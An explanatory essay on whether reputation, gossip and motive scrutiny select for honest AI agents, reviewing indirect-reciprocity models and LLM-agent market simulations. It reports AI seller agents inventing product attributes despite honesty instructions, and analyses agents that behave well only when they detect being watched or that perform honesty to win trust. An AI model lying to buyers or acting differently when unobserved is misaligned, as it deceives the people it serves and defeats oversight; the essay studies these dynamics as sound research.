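# Reputation, gossip and the scrutiny of motives: do they make populations of AI agents honest?

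## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to select for honesty?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions and its messages to others, both written as text. Companies and individuals increasingly let agents write product listings, negotiate, buy and bid for work, often with other agents on the other side. Like people, agents can rate one another, talk about one another and avoid those they distrust. Biologists and economists have studied for decades how these habits affect honesty and cooperation among people and other animals. Among AI agents, the same habits could make honest agents more common, but they could also make agents better at looking honest. A buyer who reads good reviews may have no way to tell which has happened.

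### One jacket, three sellers

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online market in which every seller is an AI agent. In each round, a seller sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, then writes its own listing. Buyers prefer listings that advertise more desirable attributes, which tempts sellers to invent some. Under competitive pressure, they did so at rates of 63 to 80 percent, despite an instruction to be honest. Misled buyers sometimes complain, and satisfied buyers sometimes do so by mistake. The platform, which never learns which claims were true, turns these complaints into a star rating that affects later sales.

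Suppose that the buyers in this market now have agents too, which share information about sellers, and that owners replace failing sellers with copies of successful ones.

Suppose three sellers offer the same jacket, and all three know it leaks. A seller who describes it as "waterproof" gains an extra $20 of sales this week but loses $100 of later sales if buyers find out. The lie is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below one in five. In general, lying is profitable on average when *g* > *pL*, where *g* is the gain from the lie, *p* is the probability of discovery and *L* is the loss if it is discovered.

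A seller with dispositional honesty tells the truth even when a lie would be profitable and go unseen, so it leaves out "waterproof" whatever the chance of discovery, *p*. A seller with strategic honesty tells the truth when, and because, a lie would cost more than it gains. It leaves the word out if the chance of discovery is one in two, but writes it if the chance is one in fifty. A seller with performed honesty tries to make a judge believe it is honest, whether or not it is. It might volunteer that the zip is stiff, because buyers' agents trust sellers who admit small flaws, and write "waterproof" wherever nobody will check. A truthful seller could also mention the zip to gain trust, so a judge can't tell from the admission alone what a seller will do when unobserved.

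As long as a lie is likely to be discovered and discovery would hurt the seller, all three sellers leave out "waterproof" and collect good ratings. They behave differently only when a lie would benefit the seller and go undetected. In that case, the dispositionally honest seller still tells the truth, while the strategic seller lies. The performer does whatever preserves the judge's good opinion, and an undetected lie preserves it as well as the truth does.

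A seller's reputation may affect how often its lies go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. With their settings, a misled buyer is between four and five times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect rating. They chose that figure rather than measuring it, but the direction is plausible, and it means that a good record makes a seller's next lie less likely to draw a complaint. Their remedy is a penalty that grows with the seller's rating. They openly aim for strategic honesty, where telling the truth is in the seller's own interest, because obedience to an instruction may fail under pressure. That is a reasonable goal for a platform, but it protects buyers only as long as complaints keep arriving.

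### How software gets selected

A population selects for honesty if honest agents become more common in it because they are honest. Selection here means any process by which more successful agents, strategies or models spread, including copying, purchase and training. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin named three requirements for it: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants propagate more than others. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems would meet these requirements and that selection would then shape the AI population in ways that harm humanity.

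For some years that argument stayed mostly abstract. Then Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population designed to meet the conditions, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running the same model, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had a language model reword its prompt, and gave the reworded prompt to a new agent.

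In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In a market that ignored errors and charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that skip their working write less and get more sums wrong. Surviving prompts in that market included the line "You are a silent calculator". Nobody told the agents the payment rule or how they had done, so they could not have planned either outcome. In a control where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 percent. That change is too noisy over ten runs to count as a finding, but it suggests that selection, not the rewording of prompts, caused the collapse.

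This experiment measured whether agents got sums right, not whether they were honest, but honesty could be affected in a similar way. Accuracy had no price in the second market, but it collapsed because it was linked to something that did. Honesty could also rise or fall without any buyer caring about it, if it happens to be linked in the underlying model to caution, long answers or anything else that buyers pay for.

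Users select as well, by taking up what works for others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose assistants played games against one another. After each generation a user looks at a random peer and may switch to that peer's set-up, under a standard formula from evolutionary game theory:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

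The number β sets how strongly a peer's success affects whether a user copies them. Willis and colleagues set it to 1 and scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a user with the lowest possible payoff copies a peer with the highest about 73 percent of the time. Users copy the peer's choice of model and a general attitude, collective or selfish. They don't copy the strategy itself, because the user who deploys an assistant usually cannot see it, so they would copy success without knowing whether honest dealing had produced it.

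Training selects among tendencies within a single model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to strengthen the tendencies behind high-scoring attempts. The next version inherits these weights, and every agent that runs on them acquires the same tendencies at once. If the procedure scores only answers, training equally strengthens a tendency to tell the truth and a tendency to say whatever scores well, wherever the two lead to the same answer.

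Agents can also pass on norms in plain language. In the simulations of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple rule-based agents copy the numerical settings of peers with higher payoffs, with small mutations. The language-model agents instead propose norms in words and vote on them. The winning norm goes to every agent as a sentence, which each model has to interpret afresh, and it shapes the next round of decisions.

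This differs from genetic inheritance in ways that affect how fast traits can evolve. An animal gets its genes from its parents, mutations are blind, and what the animal learns in its lifetime does not enter its genes. A prompt can pass between agents with no common ancestor, and whoever rewrites it can deliberately add what the last owner learned. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, stressed this inheritance of acquired traits when it announced the 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A developer who tests agents for lying and discards the liars is a breeder, while the jacket market is closer to an ecosystem because nobody controls which agents get copied.

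Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out what the faster kinds of inheritance do. In their model a fraction *f* of a lineage takes one of two actions, and that action succeeds with probability *p*. The lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*, and any mismatch costs it growth equal to

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and a population adapts only as its well-adapted members outbreed the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, populations adapt faster under Lamarckian than Darwinian evolution, and fastest under agent-directed evolution.

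If the evaluation targets a wrong value instead of *p*, the lineage converges on that value while its measured performance keeps improving. Testing more variants only makes it converge sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Lo and Zhao do not model honesty, but their argument applies to it. If the evaluation measures how honest an agent appears, fast search will find agents that appear honest, whether or not they are. Natural selection won't correct for lies that nobody ever discovers, because those lies don't hurt the agent.

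### Giving, watching and talking

Much of the theory starts from something simpler than a market. In the donation game, a donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If two agents each decide whether to give to the other, an agent's payoffs are these:

| | The other gives | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives | b − c | −c |
| The agent refuses | b | 0 |

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, an agent earns 3 by refusing and 2 by giving when its partner gives, and 0 by refusing and −1 by giving when its partner refuses. Refusing is therefore always better for the agent itself, yet two agents that both refuse earn nothing, while two that both give earn 2 each.

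Indirect reciprocity, helping those who are known to have helped others, is one way an agent can benefit from helping a stranger, because a third party may help it in return. This works through reputation, which is what others believe about an agent and use to decide how to treat it. Few agents witness any given act, so most have to rely on gossip, a report about an absent third party that may be true or false. A buyer's agent gossips when it warns another that a seller's jacket leaks, and so does a rival seller that falsely claims a good jacket leaks.

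Agents can act on what they hear through partner choice, which means choosing whom to deal with and leaving those they distrust. They can also practise motive scrutiny, which means judging an agent by why it acted as well as by what it did. For example, two sellers may publish the same false claim, one by repeating a factory's mistake and the other by making it up. An agent that scrutinises motives would try to find out where each seller's claim came from, rather than treat the sellers alike because they did the same thing.

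### An early disagreement

In January 2021, commenters on a forum post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, debated whether a process like this could produce honest AI, as it may have produced honest humans. One of Ngo's claims was that training many agents together is among the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Humans can be deceptive, manipulative and power-hungry, and competition with other humans plausibly drove the development of many such traits. Ngo thought all eight claims deserved investigation but did not believe every one was true as stated.

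A commenter replied that honesty arose in humans the same way deception did, from living among rivals. If so, it is unclear whether a system trained alone, and rewarded by people who watch its answers, would be more deceptive or less. The commenter leaned towards optimism.

Another commenter thought this was a mistake, arguing that honesty evolved because groups benefited when their members could make honest commitments, or when lying left the liar worse off. A single AI trained against a mostly unchanging set of humans is under no such pressure. Agents that evolve together might be, which gives some reason for hope, but the conditions seemed fragile. The commenter expected deception to prevail by default even among AIs, because there would be no selection between groups. The optimist replied that multi-agent training might provide that selection, or whatever else had made humans honest.

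The sceptic then cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation about kinship. Suppose a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, there is an even chance that it has the gene too, so on average five copies of the gene are saved for each one lost. For a nephew or grandchild the ratio is two and a half to one, and for distant relatives more copies are lost than saved. The optimist asked, without getting an answer, whether selection among AIs would also require those who benefit to share the trait, and whether AIs that evolved to be honest might be honest only with each other.

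Kinship between copies of a model supports the optimist's case less than it seems to. Two copies are more closely related than any siblings, so Haldane's reasoning about kin would favour treating copies well, but it would not extend to human users. The sceptic's other mechanism, making lies disadvantageous to the liar, explains strategic honesty well. It does not by itself explain why anyone would tell the truth when lying would do them no harm, and neither side distinguished between these two kinds of honesty.

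### Cooperation is a different thing

Another comment under Ngo's post observed that most existing multi-agent work only examined how agents behave in social dilemmas, where everyone gains if all cooperate but each does better by holding back. Most studies of language-model agents in this line of work still measure cooperation. Willis and colleagues score the group's total payoff. Their study and the one by Pilgrim and colleagues both build on a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which tracked how cooperation changed over ten generations of agents playing an iterated donor game.

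Cooperation and honesty often go together, but either can exist without the other. Sellers who keep a secret agreement to hold prices up cooperate with one another while deceiving their customers. An agent that announces it will give nothing, and then gives nothing, is honest but uncooperative. If agents can't communicate in a donation game, they can't lie, so a high rate of giving doesn't show whether they are truthful.

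To measure honesty, an experimenter has to know the truth, give the agent something to gain by misstating it, and remove the penalty for lying. Yang and colleagues do this with a "free-lying" condition, in which a seller's reputation stays high whatever it writes. The difference in a seller's lying with and without the penalty measures its strategic honesty. Any truthfulness that remains without the penalty may be dispositional, but it may also be strategic, because an agent that suspects an experimenter is reading its listings will think its lies could be seen.

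## What does a reputation reward?

A truthful listing resembles a gift in the donation game. The seller who leaves out "waterproof" gives up $20 of sales, which is the cost *c*, and the buyer avoids a bad purchase, which is the benefit *b*. The resemblance is loose, because players in the donation game don't claim anything. But game theorists have worked out in detail when a reputation makes giving worth its cost, even if the same two agents never meet again, and much of their work also applies to listings. Whether giving is worth its cost depends on who sees the act and on the assessment rule, which observers use to turn what they see into a good or bad reputation.

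### Counting good deeds

The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, in which an agent gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who all began each generation with a score of zero. Each player helped anyone whose score reached that player's threshold, and thresholds ranged from low enough to help everyone to high enough to help nobody. Players met at random, about 2.5 times each per generation, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. When being helped added ten times as much to a player's payoff as helping subtracted, every player had a threshold of zero after 166 generations, which is the strictest threshold at which players still help a newcomer.

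A simplified version of the model shows why this works. Suppose that only an agent's last act counts, and that everyone else is a discriminator, meaning an agent that helps those with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. An agent that refuses to help saves *c*. The next time it needs help itself, the potential donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and turns it away, so refusing costs *qb* on average. Helping pays if *qb* is greater than *c*, or

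q > c/b

The share of the records they need that donors know, *q*, must be greater than *c*/*b*, which is one third if *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Agents must also meet often enough for a record to matter. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum at (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds per generation. With the same *b* and *c*, that is five rounds if donors know half of the records and two if they know them all. The condition on *q* has the same form as the rule for kin behind Haldane's drowning child, with *q* in place of relatedness.

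Agents are less likely to know each other in a large population. When about ten random onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies in the long run made up 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and 18 percent of a population of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund also tested strategies in which a player helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and its own was still low. When everyone knew every score, players with the most common strategy stopped helping once their own score reached 1. When only some players saw each act, they kept helping until it reached 4, because any single good deed might go unnoticed.

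### The cost of refusing a cheat

Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad score, because observers count only deeds. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) call this the scoring dilemma and describe a bad image as contagious. If a player tries to help and fails, it gets a bad score. The next discriminator refuses to help that player and gets a bad score too, and so on until nobody helps. Even without such errors, cooperation rose and fell in Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations. When there were no cheats, players who helped everyone did as well as discriminators, so their numbers could grow by chance, and then cheats returned to exploit them.

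Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, set out what an assessment rule needs in order to avoid this. Write R(good, help) for the probability that observers call a donor good after it helps a good recipient, and similarly for the other cases. Let *v* be the value of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. A donor that cares only about its own payoff will help the good and refuse the bad if

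[R(good, help) − R(good, refuse)] × v > c

[R(bad, help) − R(bad, refuse)] × v < c

In the simplest case, *v* equals *b*. Under image scoring, both brackets equal 1, so the second condition requires *b* to be smaller than *c*, which is never true in a donation game. A donor that wants a good score should therefore help everyone, including cheats.

Theorists repaired image scoring by changing how observers judge someone who deals with a bad recipient. The four best-known rules agree about good recipients and differ only about bad ones:

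| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing, a donor keeps its good reputation whatever it does to a bad recipient, so the second bracket is 0. Under stern judging, it keeps its good reputation only by refusing to help, so the bracket is −1. In both cases, a donor can refuse a bad recipient and save *c* without losing reputation. Shunning also makes the bracket 0, but observers give a bad reputation to any donor that meets a bad recipient, whatever the donor does, so bad reputations spread.

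In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for successful rules. They paired each of 16 ways of acting, based on the donor's and the recipient's reputations, with each of 256 assessment rules, based on the donor's act and both reputations. Of these 4,096 combinations, eight kept cooperation high and resisted every rival way of acting despite occasional errors. Under all of the "leading eight", a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Simple standing and stern judging are the two simplest, and the other six also take the donor's own reputation into account.

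In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when three or more players contribute to a common pot. Under the most robust rules, players contribute if all the others are good, and a good player does not contribute if exactly one of the others is bad. Large language models became more punitive when given more social information, but their judgements did not follow the whole rule.

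A rule that keeps cooperation going may still be bad at starting it. In a population of cheats, stern judging and simple standing give a good name to cheats who refuse to help one another, and discriminators then help them. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators who refuse to help cheats look bad to other discriminators. Sasaki and colleagues calculated how common discriminators must be before they can take over. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and observers get one judgement in a hundred wrong, their formula puts this threshold at 34 percent of the population under any of the four rules. They propose a fifth rule, called staying, under which observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged if the recipient is bad. This lowers the threshold to about half a percent, because good discriminators keep their good names while surrounded by cheats, and the cheats keep their bad ones.

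### When observers disagree

These results assume that everyone agrees about who is good. A platform's star rating nearly meets this assumption, because every buyer sees the same number. Agents that keep their own notes on one another will sometimes disagree. The repaired rules make such disagreement dangerous, because an observer's opinion of a donor depends on its opinion of the recipient.

Suppose agent A helps agent B, but agent C misreads the act and marks A down. C later refuses to help A, believing the refusal is justified. B still thinks well of A, so it marks C down for refusing. One mistake has now led to disagreement about both A and C. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, explain how a single disagreement like this can spread through a population, even with no further mistakes, until all opinions are bad or essentially random. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues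 (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight strategies stop being stable once observers misperceive some acts. Even if one of the eight evolves, cooperation may fall considerably when errors are common.

Stern judging is the assessment rule most damaged by errors when agents judge one another privately. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, analysed all 16 rules that use only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. Under stern judging, errors accumulate until half the population thinks well of any given agent, whether that agent helps the deserving or refuses everyone, so reputation no longer rewards any behaviour.

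Simple standing can survive because observers approve of help whatever they think of the recipient. Nearly everyone who sees an agent help someone therefore forms the same opinion of the helper, which removes earlier disagreements. If observers get one judgement in ten wrong, simple standing resists every rival rule when *b* is three times *c*. But observers who call everyone good can invade when *b* is at least twenty times *c*, and image scorers can invade when *b* is barely larger than *c*.

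Stern judging looks much stronger when agents agree within groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models a population divided into groups whose members share one opinion of everybody. When individuals can move to groups whose members earn more, a group that uses stern judging can start as a minority and still take over. When individuals have to stay in their group, dividing opinion between groups undermines cooperation, and the damage grows rapidly with the number of groups. The damage is smaller if members deal mainly with their own group. The choice between stern judging and simple standing therefore depends on how well agents can reach agreement, which they might do through a central rating or gossip.

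### A million moral systems

The largest search so far is in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026). The paper defines a "moral system" as a way of acting paired with an assessment rule. There are 16 ways of acting, as in the earlier search, but here both players act at once. The assessment rule can use everything visible in an encounter, which is both players' reputations and both their acts. That allows 65,536 rules and therefore 1,048,576 systems.

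Peña and colleagues tested every system in three families of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the donation game, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does. In a snowdrift game, the best reply to a partner who defects is to cooperate, as when one of two stranded drivers has to clear the road because the other won't. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other. For each system, Peña and colleagues calculated how often players cooperate and how stable the system is. They measured stability as the share of possible payoffs at which residents do better than any rare newcomer who acts differently, averaged over the three families. Players who meant to cooperate failed 2 percent of the time, and observers assigned the wrong reputation 2 percent of the time.

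A group of 1,024 systems combined high cooperation with high stability, and they were more stable than the rest by a clear margin. All of them use a discriminating strategy, under which an agent in good standing cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. They are also all "consistent", which means that observers judge agents by exactly the standard the agents act on. Let p(x, y) be the act that the strategy prescribes to an agent with reputation x who meets a partner with reputation y. If the partner follows the strategy too, a consistent rule gives the agent a good reputation for doing p(x, y) and a bad one for doing the opposite, for every x and y.

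This fixes eight of the sixteen entries in an assessment rule. The other eight, which cover partners who depart from the strategy, can take either value, so each strategy has 2⁸ = 256 consistent rules. With four discriminating strategies, that makes 1,024 systems.

Consistency helps because agents who follow the strategy end up with good reputations more often than any newcomer who deviates from it, so cooperation goes mostly to followers. Under an inconsistent rule, some newcomer who deviates earns a good reputation at least as often as followers do, and can receive cooperation meant for them.

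The four strategies differ only in what an agent does when its own reputation is bad. A plain discriminator behaves as usual. A "contrite" discriminator cooperates with everyone, even partners with bad reputations. An "obfuscated" discriminator reverses its usual behavior, and a "petulant" one defects against everyone.

In snowdrift games, contrite newcomers can invade a population of plain discriminators. Suppose, for illustration, that both players earn 9 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone cooperator earns 6 and its partner 10. When two plain discriminators in bad standing meet, both defect and earn 0. Observers approve because the strategy prescribes defection here, and each player earns 9 in the next round. A contrite newcomer in the same position earns 6 by cooperating, gets another bad mark for it, and earns 6 again in the next round before it regains good standing.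 It earns 12 over the two rounds, compared with the plain discriminator's 9.

The reverse invasion, of contrite residents by plain discriminators, fails. Two contrite residents in bad standing cooperate, recover at once and each earn 9 twice, for a total of 18. A plain discriminator who defects against one of them earns 10, then 6 while it regains good standing, for a total of 16.

Peña and colleagues then proved a sharper result for the case where players always carry out their intentions and observers almost never err. They started from 114,688 systems in which residents nearly always cooperate and nearly all have good reputations. Only 12,800 of these can keep out unconditional defectors in every game, and 4,608 can also keep out unconditional cooperators. The systems that can keep out every alternative strategy are exactly the 256 consistent systems built on the contrite discriminator.

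All of the leading eight use discriminating strategies, but only two are consistent. One is the plain discriminator with stern judging. The other is a contrite system that Peña and colleagues call "the leading one" because it is the only one of the eight that is stable in every game. The remaining six are stable in prisoner's dilemmas but unstable in many snowdrift games, stag hunts or both.

The search assumes that a single observer judges each encounter and that everyone accepts the verdict. The result may not hold outside the model, because work on private opinions suggests the opposite. When agents judge for themselves, stern judging collapses even though it is consistent, while simple standing can survive even though it is inconsistent, approving both of helping bad partners and of refusing them. Peña and colleagues leave private opinion to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of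 the 1,024 systems would last among agents that form their own judgments.

### Consistency without honest motives

Peña and colleagues compare consistency to moral integrity and say that their successful systems "practice what they preach". The phrase fairly describes a population whose members hold others to the standard they themselves act on, but this consistency doesn't show that their motives are honest.

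The assessment rule uses two reputations and two acts, but not the motives behind the acts. Without motive scrutiny, a seller who is honest by disposition and one who acts strategically get the same assessment for the same listing. The stability test doesn't distinguish them either, because a strategy passes if deviating from it gives a lower payoff, which is also why a strategic agent would follow it.

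A reputation system can be consistent, with conduct matching judgement perfectly, and still reward behaviour that most people wouldn't call integrity. Under a consistent petulant system, an agent with a bad reputation recovers its good name by defecting against whoever it meets next. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, where people restore their standing by retaliating.

The model also leaves out the most familiar kind of hypocrisy, which is behaving well when watched and badly when not. An observer witnesses every encounter, so an agent never has to decide what to do when nobody is looking.

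### Watched and unwatched

Unseen acts don't necessarily weaken a reputation. Kim and Murase compare two kinds of missing information. If an agent's record is sometimes unavailable to the agents who meet it, cooperation is harder to sustain, because *b* must exceed *c* divided by the probability that the record is available, which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition again. If observers instead miss some acts, and an agent keeps its old reputation until someone next sees it act, cooperation is no harder to sustain. When observers see only one act in ten, each act is ten times less likely to affect the agent's reputation, but the effect lasts ten times as long.

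The two effects cancel because every act is equally likely to be seen, but they may not if agents can tell which acts are likely to be seen.

Consider an illustration with invented numbers. Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 1. In half of all encounters, someone sees what the agent does with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. A good deed that someone sees earns one later favour worth *b*, and an unseen one earns nothing. Compared with never helping, an agent gains:

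| | Visible half | Hidden half | Average per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 | 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Helps only in the visible half | 1.7 | 0 | 0.85 |

On average, others see half of what an agent does. That is above *c/b*, which is one third, so always helping beats never helping. But an agent does better still by skipping the hidden good deeds, each of which takes 1 from its payoff and returns 0.3 on average. A record of deeds therefore rewards an agent that can tell when it is watched, unless detecting this lowers its payoff by more than 0.35 per encounter.

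The agent doesn't have to be very good at telling which half it is in. If it helps whenever it believes it is in the visible half, and its belief is right with probability *a* in either half, it gains 1.2*a* − 0.35 per encounter. This is more than 0.5 when *a* is above about 0.71.

*SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found signs that the agents care about their image when a cue indicates that they are being observed. Instruction-tuned models responded to the cue less reliably than reasoning models. An agent needs almost no computation to read such a cue in its prompt. People also respond to being observed, but only slightly on average, according to the meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018).

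The illustration gives each good deed a fixed reward. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) instead models reputations that last until someone next sees the agent act. A share *p* of encounters is public and always seen, and the rest are private and seen with probability *q*. An "honest" agent helps good recipients both in public and in private, while a "hypocritical" agent helps them only in public.

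Refusing a good recipient in private saves *c*. With probability *q*, though, someone sees the refusal, and the agent then gets no help until someone sees it do good again. Let *s* = p + (1 − p)q be the chance that any given encounter is seen. The agent waits 1/*s* rounds on average, so refusing costs it *qb/s*, and the honest strategy can be stable only if

b/c > s/q

If half of all encounters are public and others see one private encounter in ten, *s* is 0.55 and honesty can be stable only if the benefit is more than 5.5 times the cost. With *b* at 3 and *c* at 1, hypocrisy can be stable but honesty cannot. Of the model's 256 rules for how others judge an agent, 48 can support the hypocritical strategy and 9 can support the honest one.

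Making more encounters public can make private conduct worse. An agent caught cheating in private can repair its name quickly when most of its encounters are public, so being caught does it less harm. If others see one private encounter in ten, the honest strategy needs a benefit of more than 1.9 times the cost when a tenth of encounters are public, and more than 9.1 times when nine tenths are. A platform that wanted honest private dealing would do better to inspect more private encounters than to make more encounters public. With half of encounters public and a benefit three times the cost, the honest strategy can be stable once others see more than one private encounter in five.

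Ohtsuki and colleagues acknowledge that their honest strategy can be read cynically, because it survives only where helping in private benefits the helper on average. Below that threshold, an agent that would still help in private gets a lower payoff than a hypocrite and dies out. Above it, that agent does exactly what a purely strategic one does.

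## Why would gossip be true?

Gossip spreads news and brings private opinions into agreement. Stern judging breaks down when agents judge one another privately, but it can work again if they compare opinions first.

### How much talk cooperation needs

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip is enough to sustain cooperation. In their model, every agent plays the donation game with every other, then judges each donor by one of its acts, picked at random. Agents disagree because they see different acts and sometimes misjudge them. In each round of gossip that follows, every agent picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent under discussion. After *T* rounds in a population of *N*, disagreement shrinks to e^(−τ) of its original size, where τ = *T*/*N*.

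The population contains discriminators, cheats and agents that help everyone, and agents copy whatever strategy earns more. Under stern judging without gossip, cheats always take over, however large the benefit *b*. With gossip, a population of discriminators can keep cheats out if τ is greater than

τ* = ln[(2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − u)))) × r/(r − r*)]

Here *r* is *b/c*, *u* is the probability that an observer misjudges an act, and *r** is the value *r* would have to exceed if everyone agreed. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and agents err 2 percent of the time both in judging and in trying to help, *r** is about 1.06 and τ* is about 0.21, so gossip has to remove only about a fifth of the disagreement. Even so, agents in a population of 100 need 21 rounds of gossip about each agent between one set of observations and the next, and agents in a population of 1,000 need more than 200.

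Agents can reach the same agreement with less communication by consulting a single source. If each agent adopts that source's opinion with probability *Q*, the effect is the same as peer gossip with τ = −ln(1 − *Q*²). In the example, *Q* has to be about 0.43, whatever the size of the population. This favours something like a central rating in a large market, although everyone then depends on one source. Even with enough gossip, cheats take over if they are common enough at the start.

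Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, explain why agreement matters so much. Let *h* be the probability that an observer thinks well of a recipient, given that the donor does. Under stern judging, helping that recipient improves the donor's reputation if the observer agrees with the donor and damages it if the observer doesn't. Ignoring errors, a good reputation is worth *b*, so helping pays if

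hb − (1 − h)b > c, or h > ½(1 + c/b)

When *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, observers must share the donor's good opinion more than two thirds of the time, but without gossip they share it only half the time.

Murase and Hilbe prove a more general result. If opinions are independent, a donor can't infer an observer's opinion of a recipient from its own. Either helping everyone or refusing everyone then yields at least as high a payoff as discriminating, so no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable. It doesn't matter whether agents come to agree by witnessing the same acts, gossiping or consulting a public institution. For the gossip model, Murase and Hilbe arrive at the same τ* and show that above it, discriminators resist invasion by agents that act in any other way. They did not test newcomers that judge others by a different rule.

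In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), simulated agents learned by trial and error, averaged their opinions with those of agents within a set distance, and were rewarded partly for their own reputation. That distance affected how much they cooperated, both in a prisoner's dilemma and in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back where agents have picked them all. In Harvest, spreading opinions also made agents more peaceful. Agents passed on their opinions exactly as they held them, so none could lie.

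### Agreement without truth

Shared opinions can support cooperation even if they are wrong. Kawakatsu and colleagues let agents garble what they hear, so that a good report sometimes becomes a bad one or the reverse. Agents need more gossip to sustain cooperation if both mistakes are equally likely, but less if they mostly turn bad reports into good ones.

Under stern judging, a bias towards bad reports can help agents cooperate. Suppose a population has 100 agents and the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to 2 percent per retelling. A slight bias makes cooperation harder, but a strong one makes it easier, and agents may then need less gossip than if they made no mistakes. They are often wrong about one another, but they share the same mistaken views, so they still agree on whom to help. Under simple standing and shunning, a bias towards bad reports only does harm.

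A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that gossip is accurate. But the bias in this model is unusually harmless because every agent has it and applies it to everyone, whereas a seller that slanders its closest competitor singles out one target.

*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) points out that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip. Simulations that include false gossip give conflicting results. Reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error, but cooperation can collapse when even a small share of agents lie to change others' reputations. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason for the difference. Models usually fix the error rate in advance, whereas lying becomes more common when it benefits the liar.

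Gossip can also do damage when it is true. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, simulated agents that tell each new partner about their previous one. Some agents always report truthfully, and others always claim that the previous partner defected. A third kind, which gossips to vent its emotions, reports defections truthfully but doesn't mention cooperation.

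When agents met at random and cooperated more with those who had cooperated before, truthful gossip made no measurable difference compared with first-hand experience alone. Both other kinds of gossip lowered cooperation. The venting agents said nothing false, but they left out good news, which gave everyone a worse reputation than they deserved. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because agents never considered whether a gossiper was reliable.

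### When slander pays

Wu and colleagues ask what a gossiper gains from the truth. A speaker tells a listener about a target, and the listener then plays a single game with that target. The speaker knows what the target is like, and the listener believes whatever it hears. The speaker has a stake in both of the others, because their success affects its own:

speaker's payoff = V(listener) × listener's payoff + V(target) × target's payoff

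Each *V* is what the speaker gains when the other agent gains 1. It is positive for an ally, negative for a rival and zero for a stranger.

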